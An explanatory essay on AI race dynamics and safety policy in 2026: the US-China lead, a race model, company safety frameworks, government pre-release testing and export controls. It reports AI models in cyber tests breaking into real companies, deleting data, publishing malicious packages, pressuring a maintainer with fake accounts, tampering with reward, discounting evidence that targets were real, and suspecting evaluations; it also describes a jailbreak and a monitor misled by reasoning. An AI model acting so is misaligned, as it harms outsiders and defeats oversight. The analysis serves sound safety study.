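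The choice of test explains part of the spread. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. Wang, like Sacks, puts the lead of American companies over Chinese ones at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford University study's finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S.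 lead".

Three to nine months is a reasonable range for the lead. All these comparisons use released models, so they don't cover either side's unreleased models. If a sevenfold advantage in computing power is worth three to nine months, the 2% from Alexander's estimate would shorten the lead by only one to three days. A one-month delay would use up between a ninth and a third of it.

Decisions about chips could change these numbers far more than the kind of safety rules Alexander assessed. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large exports of advanced chips. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing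 power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that mainly wanted to protect its lead would therefore start with chips. This doesn't refute the objection, because a government could restrict chip exports and also refuse to regulate.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how the size of a lead affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

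A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a little less than *s* − *d*, which is also roughly what that victory would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore cuts its precautions and overtakes whenever

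*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can take precautions up to *d*/*e* without losing its lead. In an invented example where full precautions would set the leader back by nine months of progress, the chance of disaster depends on the lead as follows.

| Lead | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 78% |
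| 3 months | 67% | 33% |
| 6 months | 33% | 0% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% |

The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The front runner has more time to be careful when its lead is longer. Less hostility between teams has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can raise the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The last result counts a little against disclosure rules that show rivals how close they are.

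The objection looks strong when the law in this model binds only the leader. If the lead is three months, *e* is 1 and the law requires six months of precautions, the rival can win while spending just under three months on safety. The leader then loses, and the chance of disaster stays at about 67%, the same as without the law. If the law binds both sides, the leader stays ahead and the chance of disaster falls to 33% or less.

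But the leading company's closest rival is usually another American company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another within weeks, so without regulation the relevant lead is about a month or less, and the first row of the table applies. A national rule binds all three, so it can require precautions that last as long as the American lead over China before any Chinese company benefits. With the same numbers, a law requiring three months of precautions from every American company would lower the chance of disaster from 89% to 67% without weakening the country's position. The objection therefore supports limiting how much delay a country imposes alone, but that limit is longer than the one competition imposes on any single company.

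The model assumes that coming first decides everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that this was not true of electricity. Thomas Edison grew rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electric light. If AI is similar, losing three months to China would cost American companies some sales. The concern about losing the lead matters most to people who expect AI to improve itself soon without human help, which would quickly turn a short lead into a huge one, but these people also have the most reason to fear a careless winner.

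### What rivals would do

Slowing down the United States would probably slow China too, contrary to what the objection assumes, because a follower's speed depends partly on the leader. According to the analysis that ChinaTechNews describes, China's advances are closely tied to the pace of American progress. Alexander likewise thinks that advances in one country soon reach the other, by publication or by theft. If Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, they cannot start until those models are available, so a month's delay in an American release would delay its imitators by up to a month. This protection for the leader weakens as the follower catches up and has less left to copy.

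Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than build artificial general intelligence. Alexander agrees, and concludes that rules for the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI could hurt American competitiveness more than rules for a few rich developers. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required institutions that use AI to make decisions to carry out yearly assessments for discrimination. Strange Loop Canon doubts that China's aims will stay the same, because the head of DeepSeek has said that superintelligence is possible and Beijing has redirected money quickly when it saw a strategic opening.

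There is also little evidence that rivals copy safety rules out of respect for a good example. Alexander hopes that American caution would strengthen the officials in Beijing who already want more caution. A reader replied that the European Union had also expected its AI law to make it more competitive, and that many people now blame the law for Europe's weak AI industry. Another reader attributed the weakness to older economic and cultural causes, and the two did not resolve the disagreement. China has its own checks before release, so American developers would not be competing with unregulated Chinese ones. Either government might accept duties if the other did, but they would have to negotiate this.

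Some obligations could lengthen the lead. Requiring developers to protect model weights would help keep out spies as well as criminals, and tracking where chips go would make smuggling them harder. The gain from better security may be small now, since developers already guard assets worth billions of dollars and, according to Strange Loop Canon, there is little sign that Chinese progress depends on stolen weights. Wilson expects testing to increase sales by making customers trust the products, as it does for aircraft and food. That is plausible when the customers are banks and hospitals, but Wilson's only evidence is opinion polls.

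### Days or months

The objection is much stronger against some duties than others. The delays in the table below are invented, and the shares assume that rivals do not slow down at all.

| Duty | Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents | 2 days | 2% | 1% |
| Test a finished model before release | 3 weeks | 23% | 8% |
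| Wait for government approval | 3 months | 100% | 33% |
| Stop increasing training compute for a year | Up to 12 months | More than 100% | More than 100% |

The objection is weak against disclosure and reporting rules, because a company can write a safety framework while a model is training, and an incident report occupies a few people after the event. The remaining fear is that light rules grow into heavy ones, as Strange Loop Canon says they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both expansions followed disasters, which supports Alexander's reply that a modest rule now may prevent a harsher one later.

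How much of its lead a company loses to testing and approval depends largely on whether it can work on its next model in the meantime. If it can, a three-week test makes each release three weeks late, but the delays don't accumulate. If each model must pass before the company may start on its successor, the delays add up to twelve weeks over four generations, nearly all of a three-month lead. Delaying only the release also preserves the company's private lead. Wilson notes that the military and intelligence agencies can obtain a model before the public does, so a late public release need not weaken them. The company does lose revenue, which leaves it less money for its next data center.

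Limits on development are different because they are meant to cause delay. Amodei's proposals for legislation include both sorts. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the access of an employee, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. A country that adopted only the first three would lose days or weeks. The last two could use up its whole lead if rivals kept going, and one of Astral Codex Ten's readers thinks that rules this heavy make little sense without an international agreement. Others hope that export controls can secure a lead long enough to leave time for safety work without such an agreement. One participant in a forum discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, gives this as a main reason for wanting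 America ahead.

Approval falls between the two, and how much it delays the leader depends on details that lawmakers can set. If a model may go on sale unless the agency objects within 30 days, the rule delays a safe model by at most a month. If the agency has no deadline, nobody can predict how much of its lead the leader will lose.

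## What companies do by choice: safety frameworks, the 2026 break-ins and a delayed training run

Before any law required it, several leading developers promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions 16 companies that agreed to do the same at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and 17 Chinese developers that made similar commitments. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require parts of this practice, but each company still writes its own framework and largely decides how strict it is.

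### From threshold to release

A framework is a set of if-then rules that a company writes before it knows what its next model can do. Biological weapons are the usual example. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model counts as "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It counts as "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

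The company then tests each new model against these thresholds. Testers may ask it laboratory questions that normally only specialists can answer, or compare how well novices do with and without its help. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of its weights (the trained parameters). A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait.

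The test results are often inconclusive. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model in May 2025 with its stricter safeguards. A company in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same results that those safeguards were unnecessary.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found that the three best-known frameworks all have clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, though each company uses its own terms.

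| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Version described here | February 2026, with later changes | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Trigger | Capability thresholds, linked to AI Safety Levels | "High" and "Critical" capability | Critical Capability Levels |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models |
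| Can a rival's conduct relax it? | Yes | Yes, on conditions | Yes |

Pistillo collects three complaints about the early frameworks. Their thresholds are vague, so reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help with a weapon. The frameworks also leave out some dangers. And outsiders cannot check them, partly because they differ too much to compare.

Even government testing can be optional. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. That had not happened before, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time, which may partly explain this, but nothing obliged Anthropic to wait for them to resume.

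### Stricter in some places, looser in others

Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework in September 2025 to include thresholds for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and more detail on models that might resist human control. It also extended its safety reviews to some large uses of a model inside the company, where an accident can happen long before any customer sees the model.

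Anthropic now explains its reasoning at much greater length. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues claim by claim that the risk from misaligned models is low, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may have dangerous abilities that tests do not reveal. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

Other promises have become weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and left it to other company policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its original promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. By August the company had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and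 for new biological and chemical weapons.

All three companies can relax their safeguards in response to competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic may require less if another developer passes a threshold without the same protections, and calls this a relaxation of commitments. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

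Such clauses have a reasonable argument behind them where the danger is misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a careless competitor's model, a strict filter on Claude annoys legitimate biologists and protects few people. The argument fails for accidents, because when a company's own model breaks into somebody's computers, another company's carelessness does not reduce the harm to the victim. A framework could therefore allow the exception for misuse and rule it out for loss of control.

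### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and the companies' survey answers, and sort them into 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. A panel of independent experts grades each company in each area, and the average is the company's overall grade, on the scale American schools use.

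In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+ (2.67 points), OpenAI a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind a C (2.08). xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

The institute's opinions about AI may make its grading severe, although the panel assigns the grades. A larger problem is that the panel mostly sees what companies publish, so a company that describes its precautions well can score higher than one that takes the same precautions but says little about them. The grades also came before the summer of 2026, when the top three companies all had to admit that their models had broken into other people's systems.

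### The break-ins

OpenAI disclosed the first break-in on July 21, 2026, saying that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

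The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found three incidents by the next day. The company told its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organizations on July 27, and the public on July 30. The first search missed some records. A later one covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and by September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

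All four happened during an exercise called capture the flag, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth in September |
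| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Acknowledged that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

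The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, a developer that tests its models hundreds of thousands of times will see such runs. Each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching in real time would have had plenty of time to step in.

Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

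Government testers also had trouble. AISI gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. That seems right if harm means damaged systems, but slightly too favorable if it includes the maintainer's time.

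### Anthropic's two explanations

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It argued that the models had been misinformed and that it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Six weeks later it withdrew much of this, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

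The change is based mainly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the recorded run and altered what it saw. Clearer signs that the system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the task's history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

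The more reassuring cases also looked weaker after these reruns. In July's account, the internal research model had stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped by luck the first time. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic found no single root cause for this behavior but suspects flawed tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. If a task is impossible without cheating, or easy to cheat at, rewarding success teaches the model to get around obstacles. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while the company's released models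 did nothing as severe in the same simulations.

That shows that bad tasks can produce this behavior, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic had reason to worry about its tasks. In April, before it knew of any break-in, it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

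Closing the open internet connection does not solve the whole problem, because a tendency to discount inconvenient evidence could appear in other work too. Anthropic considers that unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time.

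### Who bore the cost, and what would have prevented it

Outsiders suffered the first harm. One company lost records and control of its users' data, and a security firm had to repair its defenses after a test it did not know about. Anthropic's July disclosure contains no estimate of the damage in money. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so without the disclosure they would not have known whom to ask for compensation.

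The developers also suffered some disruption. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. AISI paused its most dangerous tests from August until about the end of September. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it used the time to restrict internet access, set up live monitoring and redesign its tests. But this disruption came only after the testers had discovered the problem and decided to act on it.

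Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The most obvious is to check that a test environment is sealed before a test begins. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, and admits that it had largely relied on this one layer of defense. It also ran its newer safeguards on the recorded incidents and found that the filters on its publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied in depth. Such filters had been switched off for the tests, as is normal, to measure what the model could do without them.

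One safeguard, an AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that could block an action as it happened reliably caught the behavior.

Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to seal the environment by default, confirm that each task has a solution, and watch the runs live. It also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is none. The difference is small but sensible, because a false statement about its surroundings gives the model a reason to doubt what it finds there.

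Existing methods could have prevented many of the AI incidents of recent years, but companies lacked a strong enough reason to use them everywhere. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring, but by its own account, that effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

In a sense, the safety frameworks also failed to account for the break-ins. They focus mostly on release, but the models did the damage during tests meant to show whether they were safe to release.

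### When a model suspects a test

Better isolation makes tests safer but does not make their results more reliable. Before a release, developers also run alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as they intend, for example whether it deceives users. These evaluations have little value if the model behaves well because it detects signs that it is being watched.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It reports AISI's finding that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

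A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, so Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that the suspicion shaped a real choice, and scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher connects the suspicion to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

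A model that thinks it is being tested could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. The usual worry is that it will behave well only when observed, but in the break-ins, models treated real companies as part of an exercise and attacked them. Anthropic asks Claude to act the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, but no developer can yet confirm that it does.

Companies therefore also need to watch their models at work. An outside review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

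### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

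*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. If they stay there for only the six weeks, that comes to about 12 years of one person's work. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

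Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Both assessments can be right. A six-week delay matters when rivals are this close, but Anthropic's researchers keep working on smaller experiments and better methods, and can use what they learn once pretraining starts. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so on this estimate the delay takes far more time from Anthropic than it gives everybody else.

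The 14-day wait looks more useful, if Anthropic keeps doing it. A newly trained model could speed up work on its successor, so the delays from waiting after each model add up over several generations. Amodei has proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

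| Length of the wait | Added time until AI fully automates AI research | Added time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Added time until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (first two estimates: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model and so don't confirm each other. They also assume that AI will soon do most AI research, without which the wait wouldn't matter. Gould and Bostock say the results are modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slower progress might provide. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers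 a promise of 14 days almost indescribably inadequate.

The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses it. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay may prevent a theft even though the next model arrives on nearly the same date. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it does so. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, and that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but the news evidently did not alarm investors.

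### What one company can do alone

A careful company can lower the risk from its own models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total of about 3%. The total falls to 2.5% if one developer halves its risk, and to 1.5% if all three do. If customers leave the careful company for its competitors, which then grow faster, part of the reduction it achieved is lost.

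One company acting alone therefore achieves much more if others copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. When a candidate chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies usually became much more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he has a stake in the answer, but events in the summer of 2026 offer some support. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search, and Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to search too.

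Publishing an incident report sets a company back far less than postponing a model, though. Axios describes the companies' position on slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic has accepted the point. Fudan University's account of Anthropic's reasoning is that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Amodei also concedes a difficulty in his own strategy, since a company influences others most when it leads, but its lead speeds up the whole field.

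Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The delay is some evidence against this, because it was a real sacrifice. But Anthropic was at the top of the rankings, so a delay was easier for it than for most companies.

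Mengesha sees a different weakness in voluntary action, which is that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and companies have made few joint plans for when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers and governments each file a plan in a registry run by a public authority, stating what events would make them act and what they would do. After a break-in like those of 2026, a company could check the registry to see which others had promised to search their records or suspend similar tests. Without strong penalties, some would promise more than they meant to deliver, so the proposal includes bonds that a company forfeits if it does not act as promised.

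A slowdown faces a similar obstacle. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace are a good first step but that the field needs a predictable, verifiable slowdown. A competitor may be willing to wait until January if Anthropic does. But Anthropic alone decides when its new model is safe enough to train, and the competitor would need a way to know that training had not already begun.

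## US government testing before release, and the blocking of two Anthropic models

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model, and the government tested it beforehand only if the company agreed. By the end of June, the government had forced Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, and OpenAI was holding back three of its own at the government's request, though Congress had passed no new law to allow this.

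### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations, which could use it to repair their systems. Outside tests supported Anthropic's description. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI found Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. When Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organizations access, beyond the roughly 50 that already had it, the White House objected on national security grounds.

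On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 that would have gone further. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House when he called off the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the change to calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and others in the industry. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according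 to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), an American spy agency, runs a system of classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A developer may ask whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and a clause in the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

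The public may have to wait more than 30 days for a model, because the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get it. The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so a developer could lose weeks before the period begins.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and builds its own, found a way around these safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

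At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee in its own offices. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

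Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Amazon's technique had made Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

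The government has not published its own evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a claim from anonymous sources that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak. If officials had good evidence of that, shutting the model down before studying the details was reasonable.

On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, provide computing power for tests,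 and warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

The government got the models withdrawn three days after their release, far faster than a formal rulemaking would have allowed. It could do this because customers use Fable over the internet and Anthropic can switch it off. A letter from Lutnick could not have recalled an open-weight model. The order also hindered research, because Anthropic's foreign staff could not work with its best model for two weeks.

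### OpenAI's preview and an unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says the government asked for this limited release. The company objects to making the practice a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

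The government asked for more caution in releasing the models than OpenAI's own rules required. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. The government has not explained what it learned during those 12 days, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

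In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework the June order called for. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

This secrecy makes it hard to tell how the government has handled later releases. If a company submits a model and launches it 30 days later, a customer can't tell whether the wait was for the review or was an ordinary delay. The White House Accord of September 29 added voluntary commitments, including outside auditors. Early review isn't an option for Chinese open-weight models. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 among CAISI's recent subjects, but CAISI had no power to delay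 the model's release in August.

### What CAISI can test and what it can require

CAISI looks for capabilities that matter to national security, and it tests the safeguards meant to contain them. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. It can also test in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its interests extend beyond hacking. In October, the company Scale AI published a benchmark for dangerous chemistry that it had made in partnership with the center, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. (The center is now called CAISSI, because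 the administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official names.)

The center has a good technical reputation and very little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's funding this year at about $15 million, a third of which is a loan. AISI, its British counterpart, is much larger.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $15 million | Almost six times as much |
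| Staff | A small team | More than three times as many |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |
| Public reports | Officials told it in June to pause reports on models | Publishes findings regularly |
| Link to political leaders | Only a minor role in the June decisions | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI |
| Can it order a test or stop a release? | No | No |

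The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several weaknesses that Britain's AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI has done the job better. This is fairly weak evidence, since CAISI may report its findings privately or in classified form. More money would not give either body the power to insist on a test, and AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release despite its larger budget.

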